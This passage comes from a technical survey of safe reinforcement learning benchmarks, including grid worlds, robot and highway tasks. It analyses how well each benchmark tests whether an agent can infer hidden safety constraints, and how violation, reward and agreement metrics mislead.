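R* is also a poor measure of violations, as EPO-Safe's results showed. An agent that stands still for 100 steps violates nothing but scores −100, far less than one that traps the box on its way to the goal. Leike and colleagues deliberately combined safety and progress in R* so that it could serve as the true reward. To test constraint learning, a designer should count violations separately.

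### Bridge Crossing and Colour Bomb

MASA's *Bridge Crossing* is a 20 by 20 grid with a slip probability of 0.04. The agent starts in the lower-left corner, the goal fills the top seven rows, and a band of lava lies between them. The propositions are start, goal and lava, and the rule is to stay out of the lava.

In version 1, the lava covers the left eight columns and the right nine, leaving a bridge three cells wide. Each step along the edge of the bridge carries a 1% chance of slipping into the lava, whereas an agent in the middle column would have to slip twice to reach the lava. In version 2, the lava covers most of the middle. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain that going straight up from the start is too risky, so the agent has to learn to go round the right-hand side.

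MASA's *Colour Bomb Grid World* has a slip probability of 0.1 and comes in three versions:

- **Version 1** is a 9 by 9 grid with walls, bombs and regions coloured green, yellow, blue and pink. The agent earns 1 point for reaching yellow, blue or pink, which ends the episode. Green has a label but no reward.
- **Version 2** is a 15 by 15 grid with five rewarding colours and a new label, "medic". After reaching a colour, the agent moves to a random starting cell and continues. It never slips on a medic cell.
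- **Version 3** uses the same map, but only one colour earns a reward at a time. With five possible active colours, it has 1,125 states.

Goodall and Belardinelli use three rules across the first two versions. The first forbids bomb cells and needs an automaton with 2 states. The second requires an agent that enters a bomb cell to stay there for one more step, and needs 4 states. The third, used only in version 2, requires an agent that enters a bomb cell to reach a medic cell and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. It needs 22 states.

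Every possible run satisfies the printed formulas for the second and third rules, presumably because of typos. The code must use stricter versions, since ordinary Q-learning broke both rules in every measured episode of version 2. Anyone who reuses these environments should therefore check the rules in the code.

Colour Bomb resembles a grid in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The table compares that rule with the first two rules in the newer version.

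| What the agent does | Never enter a bomb cell | At most two steps in a row | Stay for one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crosses a bomb cell without stopping** | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| **Spends two steps on it** | unsafe | safe | safe |
| **Spends three steps on it** | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

An agent that can identify every bomb still cannot tell from the map which of these rules applies.

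Results from different papers may not be comparable, even when the environments share a name. For example, in the 2025 experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent could not choose to stay in place, episodes of Bridge Crossing lasted up to 600 steps instead of 400, and the rewarding colours in the larger Colour Bomb grid changed at random.

### Lava and written rules

MiniGrid is a popular library of grid environments. In Farama's *Lava Gap*, the agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava, and its written mission includes avoiding the lava. In Farama's *Crossing*, each river of lava has a single safe crossing point. In both environments, touching lava ends the episode.

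*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) extends the library with MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles, actions that may repeat by accident, and other agents that can patrol or chase. The software translates each grid into a formal model automatically, but the user must state the safety property. In the slippery cliff environment, the property refers to the label "AgentLava", which is true when the agent is in lava. The software calculates the risk of each action before training and blocks those above a threshold of 1% or 0.1%.

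The agent also loses a point when it slips into the lava, so it learns about the rule from the reward as well as the shield. Without the shield, it earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer's experiment therefore shows that enforcing a known rule is useful, but not that an unknown rule can be discovered.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, give the rule as free text. Their benchmark, HazardWorld, includes a 13 by 13 grid without slips, in which the agent sees the 7 by 7 cells around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key while avoiding lava, water or grass, depending on the text. They gathered 984 texts from crowdworkers, covering three kinds of constraint:

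- **Budgetary:** the agent may walk on lava up to five times.
- **Relational:** the agent must stay more than two steps away from water.
- **Sequential:** the agent must not walk on water after walking on grass.

During training, the agent receives a cost when it breaks the rule. In the evaluation, it gets new maps and new texts, and it no longer receives costs. Collecting the key, which added 3 points in training, now subtracts 3, so the agent has to apply its understanding of the text to a different task. One part of the agent's network marks each visible cell as forbidden or permitted and predicts how many visits the text allows. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times more reward than earlier methods, but say that the benchmark is far from solved.

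### Which suites hand over the rule

| Environment | How the agent gets the rule | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Gridworlds, specification problems** | mostly no evidence in the original version | generally safe tendencies |
| **Bridge Crossing and Colour Bomb** | the designer supplies the labels and the rule | safe control |
| **MiniGridSafe** | the user gives the rule to the shield, and lava reduces the reward | safe control |
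| **Lava Gap** | the mission text forbids lava, and lava ends the episode | obedience and navigation |
| **HazardWorld** | a text states the rule in each episode | reading and obedience |

In their standard form, none of these suites tests whether an agent can infer an unknown constraint from evidence. They are still useful, because an agent that has inferred the right rule must also be able to follow it. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, one Qwen model still did not do well in Boat Race after being told to complete laps. The instruction raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but a Qwen model that reasons at length scored 48 without it.

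HazardWorld comes closest to a test of constraint learning. It already varies the rule between episodes, so an agent cannot assume that lava is always dangerous. Removing the text that states the rule, while keeping the costs, would force the agent to infer each rule from experience.

### Turning Colour Bomb into a test of constraint learning

A designer could convert version 1 of Colour Bomb as follows:

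1. **Keep the labels visible but change their names.** "Bomb" could become "K", for example. The models in Çağatan and Zhao's tests recognised the letter L as lava, so familiar names and symbols can reveal the answer.
2. **Choose the forbidden labels at random.** The choice can include the rewarding colours as long as one remains permitted. With green, yellow, blue, pink and bomb as candidates, there are 28 possible bans, including a ban on nothing. The designer should discard any ban that makes every goal unreachable.
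3. **Remove other clues.** At each step, MASA reports the cost and whether the agent has broken the rule. The evaluator needs this information, but the agent must not receive it.
4. **Choose the feedback.** The agent could receive costs, verdicts or demonstrations.
5. **Score the learned rule as well as the behaviour.** The evaluator should compare the learned ban with the true one, count violations and measure reward.

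The difficulty depends heavily on the feedback. If the agent receives a cost signal as soon as it enters a forbidden cell, it can learn which of the five labels are forbidden by visiting each one once, so the task barely tests inference. If it is told only whether each episode was safe, it has to infer which of the labels it encountered made an episode unsafe.

Version 2 is much less suitable for verdicts on whole episodes. In 250 steps, ordinary Q-learning reached a coloured goal about 33 times and entered a bomb cell in every episode. If bombs were forbidden, every episode would be judged "unsafe", and the agent would have no safe episodes for comparison. Shorter episodes or more frequent verdicts would solve this problem.

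Demonstrations pose a different problem in version 1, where an expert may avoid a region for no particular reason. The agent earns 1 point at the goal and has no penalty for taking longer, so a detour doesn't reduce the expert's return unless the designer discounts later rewards. A penalty of one point per step, as in several of the AI Safety Gridworlds, would make detours more informative, although this also depends on the alternative routes.

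Under the medic rule in version 2, ordinary Q-learning earned 32.7 points per episode and was never safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's shielded agent, which knew the rule and the transition probabilities, earned 26.3 points and was safe in 99.7% of episodes. An agent that had to infer the rule could aim for a similar result. If it were equally safe but earned much less, it would probably have forbidden too much.

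### What the agent can see

A MASA agent normally observes only the number of its cell. The labels are available separately, and the agent can use them only if the designer adds them to the observation. Without them, the agent can learn that cell 37 is dangerous, but not that all cells with bombs are.

An agent that sees only the label of its current cell may still break a rule it has learned perfectly. If bombs are forbidden, it would discover each one on a new map only by stepping on it. The 7 by 7 view in HazardWorld avoids this problem by showing hazards before the agent reaches them.

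*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) compares two levels of visibility in 5 by 5 grids with one lava cell. In the "Full" setting, the agent sees the entire map. In "Reveal", it sees only 3 by 3 cells at a time and uncovers the rest as it moves. The paper counts running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering lava as a catastrophe. This distinction is also useful for testing constraint learning, because an agent with a limited view may have good reason to be slow.

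Nearby labels should be visible if the aim is to test whether the agent can infer a rule. If they are hidden, the agent must also recognise what is in each cell, and readers cannot tell from a single violation rate whether a failure came from recognising the cells or inferring the rule.

### Whether a violation ends the episode

MASA's *Core Concepts* describes environments that represent a hard constraint by ending the episode at the first violation. This is realistic if the hazard would destroy the robot, but it can also reveal the constraint to the agent.

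In MASA's version of Bridge Crossing, lava ends the episode without a reward, so even an agent trained only to maximize reward has to avoid it. Goodall and Belardinelli ran ordinary Q-learning, with no safety constraint, on version 2, and 98.6% of its episodes were safe. On version 1, only 37% were safe, with large differences between seeds, probably because many agents never found the bridge and so had no reward to learn from.

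Colour Bomb gives the opposite result because the agent can cross a bomb and still collect its reward. Ordinary Q-learning did so in every episode of version 2. The earlier version of Bridge Crossing must have worked similarly, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that, ignoring safety, the best route went straight up.

A designer can check for this problem by training an agent on the reward alone. If that agent obeys the hidden rule, other agents' low violation rates are not evidence that they have inferred it.

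Ending the episode at the first violation also makes verdicts more informative, because the last step of an unsafe run must be the one at fault. This removes the credit assignment problem, but the environment can then no longer test rules about what to do after entering a hazard, such as the medic rule.

### Whether labels occur together

In Colour Bomb and Bridge Crossing, a cell has at most one label. The grid in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* has exactly one active feature per cell. This makes the results easy to read, but these grids cannot express rules about combinations of labels. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli use a rule in one of their robot tasks that forbids "hazard" and "vase" from being true at the same time but permits either alone.

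Allowing several propositions in one cell also makes the search harder. Suppose there are three propositions and unlabelled cells are always safe. With at most one proposition per cell, there are 8 possible bans. If propositions can occur together, there are 7 non-empty label sets and therefore 2⁷, or 128, possible bans.

Labels that always occur together make it unclear which one the constraint depends on. Suppose the labels "water" and "cold" always appear on the same cells, and the agent is told that entering one of these cells is unsafe. The true rule might forbid water, cold cells, or only cells that are both. All three rules forbid the same cells on this map, so no evidence from it can distinguish them. To distinguish them, the designer needs some cells that are wet but not cold and others that are cold but not wet.

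Some overlap between labels is hard to avoid when they describe a cell's surroundings. In the grids used by Tappler and colleagues, a cell's labels can include both its terrain and whether an adjacent cell contains a pit. A learner trained on only a few maps might attribute accidents caused by the pit to the terrain. A designer can reduce this risk by placing pits next to several kinds of terrain.

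### Whether the layout changes

An agent trained and tested on the same map can succeed by memorising which cells are dangerous. Version 1 of Colour Bomb has 81 cells but only six labels, so a rule about labels is much simpler than a list of cells. Testing on a new map shows whether the agent has learned the rule or memorised the cells.

In one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the shortest route during training runs beside a lake of lava. In the test, the lava has moved by one row and blocks that route. DeepMind found that A2C and Rainbow both generalised poorly. HazardWorld varies the maps more, using 10,000 random maps for training and 5,000 others for evaluation.

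An agent can fail on a new map without having misunderstood the rule. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested scored between −55 and −7 in the shifted-lava environment, where the maximum is about 40. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini identified the lava correctly but moved up into it because it mistook its own position for one in line with the safe gap.

A new map can also contain a label that was absent from training. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), an expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that included a fifth. The agent planned for the worst rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour, and the mix of terrain it crossed closely resembled the expert's. This caution is sensible, but it is not evidence that the agent learned anything about the fifth terrain. A test should include harmless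 new labels as well as dangerous ones, because an agent that avoids everything new would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

### Environments with unknown propositions

Several published environments have a hidden rule. One of the text scenarios in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* replaces the grid with a queue of support tickets. Resolving a ticket earns one point on both the visible and the hidden score, while closing it unresolved earns three visible points and loses one hidden point. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, some cells have limits that are also hidden. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent on an island learns from its own experience how many steps it is from the water.

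In these environments, the agent can already observe the actions or cells that the rule concerns. No standard grid world appears to exist for the harder case, where the rule depends on a safety proposition missing from the agent's labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* uses an unlabelled grid, but for a task rather than a prohibition.

Version 2 of Colour Bomb could provide such a test if the designer kept the medic rule but removed "medic" from the labels that the agent receives. A safe run and an unsafe one could then have the same trace, as in the charging task without the carpet label. The agent would have to use the cell numbers to discover that some unlabelled cells are special. The designer would also need to restore slipping on the medic cells. They are the only cells where the agent never slips, so it could otherwise identify them from its movements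 without learning anything about safety.

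## Robot and driving benchmarks and how they are scored

When a robot moves through continuous space, an evaluator cannot check a learned constraint cell by cell, as in a grid world. Early studies were also hard to compare because researchers often used their own environments, rules and demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first shared benchmark for learning constraints from demonstrations.

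### Robots with hidden position limits

Five of the benchmark's tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Three legged robots, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker, must not go further back than x = −3. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, this rule comes from the tests by Anwar and colleagues. Swimmer moves forwards more easily than backwards and must not go past x = 0.5. In Biased Pendulum, a cart balances a pole and must not go left of x = −0.015. The reward is 0.1 per step when the cart is to the right of x = 0 and 1 per step when it is to the left of x = −0.01.

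Liu and colleagues checked that these limits matter and found that agents trained on the reward alone tended to break them, while agents that knew the limits usually had to give up some reward. Biased Pendulum is a weaker test in this respect because the cart can earn the full reward in the permitted band between −0.015 and −0.01, so an expert with perfect control would gain nothing by going further left.

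### Driving among recorded traffic

The other tasks use HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements on German highways. Liu and colleagues divided it into 3,041 scenarios. In each episode, the agent controls one car while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. It observes 76 numbers, such as the car's speed and the distances to nearby vehicles, and must reach a destination in time without crashing or leaving the road. One version has a hidden speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other has a hidden minimum distance of 20 m to other vehicles.

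The researchers chose these thresholds to make the test workable. With a limit of 30 or 35 m/s, the car was often speeding before the agent acted. With a minimum distance of 40 or 60 m, even an agent given the rule drove badly, because it kept leaving the road to maintain the gap. At the average speed in the data, about 30 m/s, a distance of 20 m is a gap of two thirds of a second. The usual recommendation is two seconds, so an agent can pass this test and still follow too closely.

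### Experts and learners

Liu and colleagues used trained expert agents, rather than the human drivers in the traffic data, to produce the demonstrations. Nobody knows exactly which limits those drivers followed, so an evaluator would have no true constraint to compare with the learned one. The researchers trained the experts on the true rule with PPO-Lagrangian, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the penalty for violations during training, then recorded the experts' runs and discarded any that broke the rule. The remaining runs are safe but not necessarily optimal, and on some easier tasks the learners did better than the expert.

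The benchmark compares four learners. Anwar and colleagues had already tested three of them: a classifier, a variant of the imitation method GAIL, and neural ICRL. The benchmark paper introduced the fourth, VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints. Its agent must satisfy several constraints sampled from that distribution, which makes the agent more cautious.

Each cell in the table shows the share of runs with a violation, then the average reward before the first violation.

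| Task | GAIL variant | Classifier | Neural ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half-Cheetah** | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| **Ant** | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| **Biased Pendulum** | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| **Walker** | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| **Swimmer** | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
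| **Highway, speed** | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| **Highway, distance** | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

VICRL earned the most reward on four of the seven tasks. On the highway, the rewards of VICRL, neural ICRL and the classifier differ by less than 3 points, with standard deviations of 10 to 12, so the table gives little reason to prefer one over the others there.

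Liu and colleagues also trained an expert to obey both highway rules at once and gave its demonstrations to the same learners. Compared with the single-rule tests, reward fell sharply while violation rates barely changed. The learners may have forbidden too much, which violation rates don't measure, or they may have learned both rules well and earned less because driving under both may be harder.

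Later work has extended the robot tasks. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten, including some that limit speed, joint movement or thigh angle. In the 2026 tests of Counterfactual KKT, Zhang and colleagues still measured between 3 and 74 unsafe steps per 1,000, depending on the robot. Tasks with similar names can have different rules. For the Hopper robot, the survey gives a limit of 0.3 on the leg's angular velocity, while Zhang and colleagues apply the same number to the angle of the foot joint.

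### What each score misses

The benchmark's violation rate is the share of runs that break the rule at least once. Other studies use the share of steps that are unsafe. A robot that breaks the rule for one step in every 1,000-step run has a violation rate of 100% by the first measure and 0.1% by the second. Neither measure shows whether the agent was doing its task. For example, the GAIL variant had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but it also left the road much more often than the other methods.

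A low violation rate can also result from a constraint that is too strict. When Liu and colleagues added a moderate amount of random noise to the robots' movements, violations sometimes fell, because the learners inferred stricter constraints. These stricter constraints improved safety but not constraint recovery.

The second score, feasible reward, is defined in the paper's main text as the reward collected up to the first violation. Agents that stay safe by doing nothing score poorly on it, but it can favour an unsafe agent that earns reward quickly. An agent that collects 800 points and then breaks the rule in every run scores higher than one that safely collects 500. On Walker, neural ICRL has the highest feasible reward although it broke the rule in 19% of runs, while two methods with no violations earned less than half as much. Some captions instead describe feasible reward as reward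 from runs with no violation at all, which would exclude the 800 points.

Agreement metrics test the learned constraint directly by checking whether it classifies sampled states or steps correctly. Accuracy can mislead when few states are forbidden. If 5% are forbidden, a learner that forbids nothing is 95% accurate. Precision and recall, with forbidden states as the positive class, are more informative.

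In the benchmark's own 7 by 7 grids, most methods matched the expert's behaviour well, but the constraints they learned were usually too large.

Agreement also depends on which set of states the evaluator treats as the truth. Suppose 10 states break the rule and 5 more lead there inevitably. The 10 are the failure set, and all 15 make up the backward reachable tube. A learner that forbids all 15 has perfect precision measured against the tube, but only 67% measured against the failure set. Qadri and colleagues leave unclear which set they used for their simulated cars. Their caption describes a comparison with the failure set, but in the text they use the scores as evidence that the learned constraint resembles the tube.

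A transfer test applies the learned constraint to a new task, map or robot and trains a new policy under it. For example, Cho and colleagues transferred their learned formulas to randomly generated environments, trained a policy in each, and recorded 1,000 runs per policy. Transfer tests come closest to how a designer would use a learned constraint. But the new policy may do poorly only because it trained badly, or do well because the new task never required the agent to go anywhere the learner had wrongly forbidden.

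### Two agents with the same violation rate

Suppose a robot earns more reward the further it gets from its starting point at x = 0, in either direction. It runs faster backwards, but a hidden rule forbids going below x = −3, so the experts all run forwards. From their demonstrations, agent A learns the true rule, while agent B learns "never step backwards".

Both agents run forwards in the original task, so both have a violation rate of zero and the same feasible reward. To measure agreement, an evaluator could check a forward and a backward step at each whole number from −10 to 10, and count a step as forbidden if it starts behind −3. Of these 42 steps, 14 are forbidden. Agent B bans all 21 backward steps, of which only 7 are truly forbidden, and permits the 7 forbidden forward steps. Its precision is 33% and its recall is 50%, while agent A scores 100% on both.

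Transfer to a new task or new dynamics also distinguishes the two agents. If the new goal is at x = −2, agent A walks back to it and agent B never arrives, although neither breaks the true rule. Agent B's own rule is too strict because it forbids all backward steps. Now suppose the robot stands on a treadmill that slowly carries it backwards, and the reward is for saving energy. Agent A steps forwards before it reaches −3. Agent B stands still and the treadmill carries it over the line, so its rule is also unsafe because it forbids only backward steps.

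### Converting suites that supply the cost

There are many more environments for safe control, where the agent is told when it violates a constraint. OpenAI's Safety Gym has three robots that reach goals, press buttons or push objects in a cluttered space. When a robot runs into the clutter, it receives a cost, separate from the reward. The suite scores algorithms by their final reward, their final cost and their average cost over training. OpenAI listed learning these costs from implicit specifications, such as human preferences, as an open problem.

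Safety-Gymnasium is a later suite in the same style. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer one with eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels, and a peak simulation speed 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. The tasks include walking under a low ceiling, keeping chosen legs off the ground and staying below a speed limit. An agent counts as safe if its total cost per episode is below 25. Of seven safe reinforcement learning methods, PPO-Lagrangian met this limit most often, in 96% of cases, but it rarely earned the highest reward. All seven methods received the cost signal, so these results measure control under a known constraint.

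To test constraint learning, a designer would have to hide the cost from the learner and supply other evidence, as in the conversion of Colour Bomb. The budget of 25 complicates this because an expert may stay within it and still touch several hazards, and some algorithms would treat those contacts as proof that hazards are permitted. The designer could keep only expert runs with zero cost, or make the budget part of what the learner must infer.

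The same check used for grids, training an agent on the reward alone, rules out some of the tasks. In CRAX, such an agent stayed within the budget on the easiest versions of two tasks, one with a low ceiling and one with hazards along a path. At the highest difficulty, it exceeded the budget on all eight tasks, so those versions are better candidates.

Finally, the rule should vary, because when a robot senses only goals and hazards, "avoid everything except goals" is a good guess even without evidence. The hardest version of the CRAX goal task has 12 hazards that the robot can pass through and 8 solid ones, so a designer could choose at random which kind is harmful. In the speed task, Ant's limit is 2.62, 1.97 or 1.31 m/s, depending on the difficulty. A designer could draw a limit from this range and compare it with the limit the learner infers.

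CRAX's speed would also help because ICRL has to train a policy repeatedly, which is why Qadri and colleagues used only about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. Fast simulation also makes it easier to repeat experiments with more seeds. On the easiest CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. The highway results above come from three seeds and the robot results from five, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

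### Whether trained experts are too easy to learn from

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on Safety-Gymnasium, giving the learners human demonstrations instead of the cost. In the task with goals among hazards, neural ICRL with its best tuned settings had an average cost of 63 per episode, the same as VICRL. Both methods train their policies with PPO, which had a cost of 57 to 61 without any constraint. The constraints they inferred from the demonstrations therefore did not reduce the cost.

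Papadopoulos and Vouros rank the methods by dividing the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to an unconstrained agent. An agent that earned no reward and incurred no cost would score 100/100, or 1. The best method scored 0.38 on the hazard task and 0.68 on the button task, so a robot that stayed still would have outscored every method on both tasks if nothing ran into it.

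These results raise doubts about benchmarks that use trained agents as experts. Such an expert behaves consistently and pursues exactly the reward that the learner is given. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the expert also trains with PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm that most of the learners use for their own policies. People are less consistent, and may take a detour out of habit or clumsiness with the controls. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on human and artificial demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that algorithms tested only on artificial data may perform badly with human data. Their study concerns imitation, but constraint learners use the same kind of data.

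Liu and colleagues can reply that evaluation requires knowing the true constraint, which nobody knows for real drivers. Trained experts also let researchers control the quality of the data. For example, Liu and colleagues varied the share of Half-Cheetah demonstrations with violations from 20% to 80%. Neural ICRL performed best, although it too did much worse at 80%.

The reply justifies using trained experts for recorded traffic, but not for simulators in general. Papadopoulos and Vouros collected human demonstrations of a task whose true cost the software could calculate, so they had both human data and a known rule. Still, their results do not prove that human data caused the failure on the hazard task, because they did not test the same learners on that task with demonstrations from a trained expert.

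Human demonstrators sometimes earn more reward than the unconstrained agent. On the box-pushing task, the human earned about five times as much, so the agent had not found any higher-reward behavior that the human might have been avoiding.

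## How the number of routes limits what can be measured

An expert's detour is evidence of a constraint only if the map also contains a shorter route. The map therefore limits what any algorithm can learn from demonstrations. This limit depends on route multiplicity, which is the number of distinct routes from start to goal and how they differ in length and labels.

### Three labelled routes

Suppose three separate routes lead from a start to a goal. One takes 4 steps and crosses a cell labelled a, one takes 6 steps and crosses b, and one takes 8 steps and crosses c. The designer may forbid any set of labels as long as at least one route stays open. Three labels have eight subsets, and only banning all three closes every route, so seven constraints are possible. An optimal expert takes the shortest permitted route.

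| Expert's route | What it proves | Constraints still possible |
|---|---|---|
| **4 steps, through a** | a is permitted | no ban, {b}, {c}, {b, c} |
| **6 steps, through b** | a is forbidden, b is permitted | {a}, {a, c} |
| **8 steps, through c** | a and b are forbidden, c is permitted | {a, b} |

An expert that takes the route through a reveals nothing about whether b or c is forbidden, because it would take that route either way. More demonstrations on the same map don't help, since an optimal expert repeats its choice.

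If the seven constraints are equally likely, even a perfect learner will name the right one only three times in seven on average, because a single demonstration shows one of three behaviours and the learner can give only one answer to each. With n routes of this kind, there are 2ⁿ − 1 constraints but only n behaviours, so the best possible accuracy falls as routes are added. With four routes, it is 4 in 15.

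At the other extreme, if the only route crosses a, the agent can succeed only if a is permitted. The answer is fixed before any demonstration, so the learner would score 100% without learning anything.

These counts assume a hard constraint and a perfect expert. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy may divide its trips between two routes, as in the grid used by Zheng and Ratliff, so an expert seen on the route through a might still be limiting how often it goes there. If the expert sometimes takes a longer route by mistake, a detour makes a ban more likely but doesn't prove it, as in the earlier two-route calculation.

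### A detour that is always safe

Adding an unlabelled route of 10 steps lets the designer forbid all three labels. All eight constraints are then possible, and the expert takes the new route only when a, b and c are all forbidden.

An agent that always takes the 10-step route never breaks the rule, although it has learned nothing. Its reward shows this lack of learning, because it always needs 10 steps, whereas an agent that has been told the rule needs an average of 5.75 over the eight constraints.

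Reward is less helpful for comparing agents that have learned different rules. Suppose two agents each watch one expert run. A cautious agent forbids every label the expert did not use, and a permissive agent forbids only the labels that the run proves are forbidden. The table compares them on the original map and on a second map that swaps a and c, putting c on the 4-step route and a on the 8-step route. For each agent and map, it gives the number of constraints, out of eight, under which the agent breaks the rule, then the agent's average number of steps.

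| Agent | Original map | Swapped map |
|---|---|---|
| **Told the rule** | 0 / 5.75 | 0 / 5.75 |
| **Cautious** | 0 / 5.75 | 0 / 7.25 |
| **Permissive** | 0 / 5.75 | 3 / 4.75 |
| **Always takes the 10-step route** | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| **Ignores the rule** | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

On the original map, the cautious and permissive agents are indistinguishable from an agent that knows the rule. On the swapped map, the cautious agent wastes steps and the permissive agent breaks the rule. Counting exact matches with the true constraint would not separate the two, because each is right in four cases out of eight. Precision and recall would separate them, because the cautious agent forbids too much and the permissive agent forbids too little.

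### Ties and shared labels

The number of routes is a poor guide on its own. The table shows, for each of five layouts, how many constraints remain possible after one run by an optimal expert. The first two layouts are the maps already described.

| Layout | At the start | Run through a | Run through b | Run through c | Unlabelled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4, 6 and 8 steps** | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
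| **The same, plus an unlabelled 10-step route** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **6, 6 and 8 steps** | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| **4, 6 and 8 steps, with a also on the 6-step route** | 6 | 4 | never happens | 2 | – |
| **4, 6 and 8 steps, with b also on the 4-step route** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

In the layout with two 6-step routes, an expert that goes through b might have picked one of two equal routes, so its choice doesn't show whether a is forbidden. Repeated runs help if the expert tosses a coin each time, because ten runs through b and none through a would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if both were permitted. But more runs don't help if the expert always turns left when routes are equal.

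An open grid often has many equally short routes between two cells. *HALMA* (2021) gives the number of shortest paths between two opposite corners as C(m + n − 2, n − 1), the number of ways to choose n − 1 moves out of m + n − 2, which is correct if m and n are the width and height of the area in cells. In an open 9 by 9 grid, there are 12,870 shortest paths between opposite corners, and 4,900 of them cross the centre. A ban on the centre doesn't lengthen the expert's route, because 7,970 equally short paths remain. If the expert chooses among the permitted shortest paths at random, a run that misses the centre is only 1.6 times as likely with the ban as without it, although ten such runs are about 120 times as likely. Only one shortest path crosses each of the other two corners, so demonstrations would hardly ever reveal a ban there.

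When routes share labels, a route may provide no information about the constraints. If the 6-step route has both a and b, the expert never takes it, because whenever it is open, the shorter route through a is open too. We then can't learn from the expert's behaviour whether b is forbidden. But if b is also on the 4-step route, every run narrows six possible constraints to two. A designer therefore has to check which labels occur together on each route as well as how many routes there are.

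### Treating cheaper routes as unsafe

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this kind of elimination into an algorithm. They assume that the learner knows what the expert is trying to minimise, such as distance. Their method has three steps:

1. Mark every cell on a demonstrated path as safe.
2. Find cheaper paths with the same start and goal. Since an optimal expert passed them up, each must contain at least one unsafe cell.
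3. Find every set of unsafe cells that fits both kinds of path.

Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The sum of O(z) must be 0 along each demonstrated path and at least 1 along each lower-cost path.

In a test on a 5 by 5 grid, the agent could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and had to avoid a U-shaped region. The 25 cells allow 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The table shows how many remained.

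| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe paths only** | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| **Safe paths and cheaper unused paths** | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited, and each of those could be safe or forbidden, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. The experts also passed up better-scoring routes that they could have taken. Those routes provided most of the information about what was forbidden, reducing the 256 possibilities to 3.

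The last three candidates differ in only two cells. No start and goal give a shorter path through just one of these cells, so either or both could be unsafe. The same ambiguity would arise with the labelled routes if a and b were both on a single 4-step route and the expert took a 6-step route around it.

Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can be certain a state is unsafe only if it lies within one step of the edge of the unsafe region. In a wide lake of lava, any path to the middle has already crossed the edge, so the learner can't tell whether the middle is also forbidden. A straight demonstration gives the learner even less information if the expert minimises distance, because there is no shorter path to compare it with. In the single-route case, where only one sequence of actions leads from start to goal, there are no alternative paths to compare.

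The difference in length between routes matters when experts are imperfect. If an expert's path may be up to 50% longer than the best one, taking the 6-step route shows only that b is permitted, because the best route might be the 4-step one. Taking the 8-step route still shows that a is forbidden, but no longer shows anything about b. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated paths as certainly unsafe only if their cost was more than 10% below that of the driver's own path, and gave those with a smaller difference a lower probability of being unsafe.

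Learning a constraint on a feature can take much less evidence than learning a constraint on cells. In another test, a robot crossed hilly ground and had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. One demonstration was enough to recover that limit exactly, because evidence about one slope applied to every place on the map with the same slope.

### A second expert with different preferences

Recording a second expert can also make more constraints distinguishable without adding routes to the map. Suppose this expert prefers the terrain around c and ranks the routes in the opposite order, with c best and a worst. Across the seven constraints, the two experts then produce six different pairs of routes. Only "no ban" and a ban on b cannot be told apart, because in both cases the first expert goes through a and the second through c. The ceiling on exact recovery therefore rises from 3 in 7 to 6 in 7.

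Similarly, the ten AntMaze tasks used by Kim and colleagues worked because they made different parts of the maze worth visiting. With only one task, the learned constraint included walls that did not exist.

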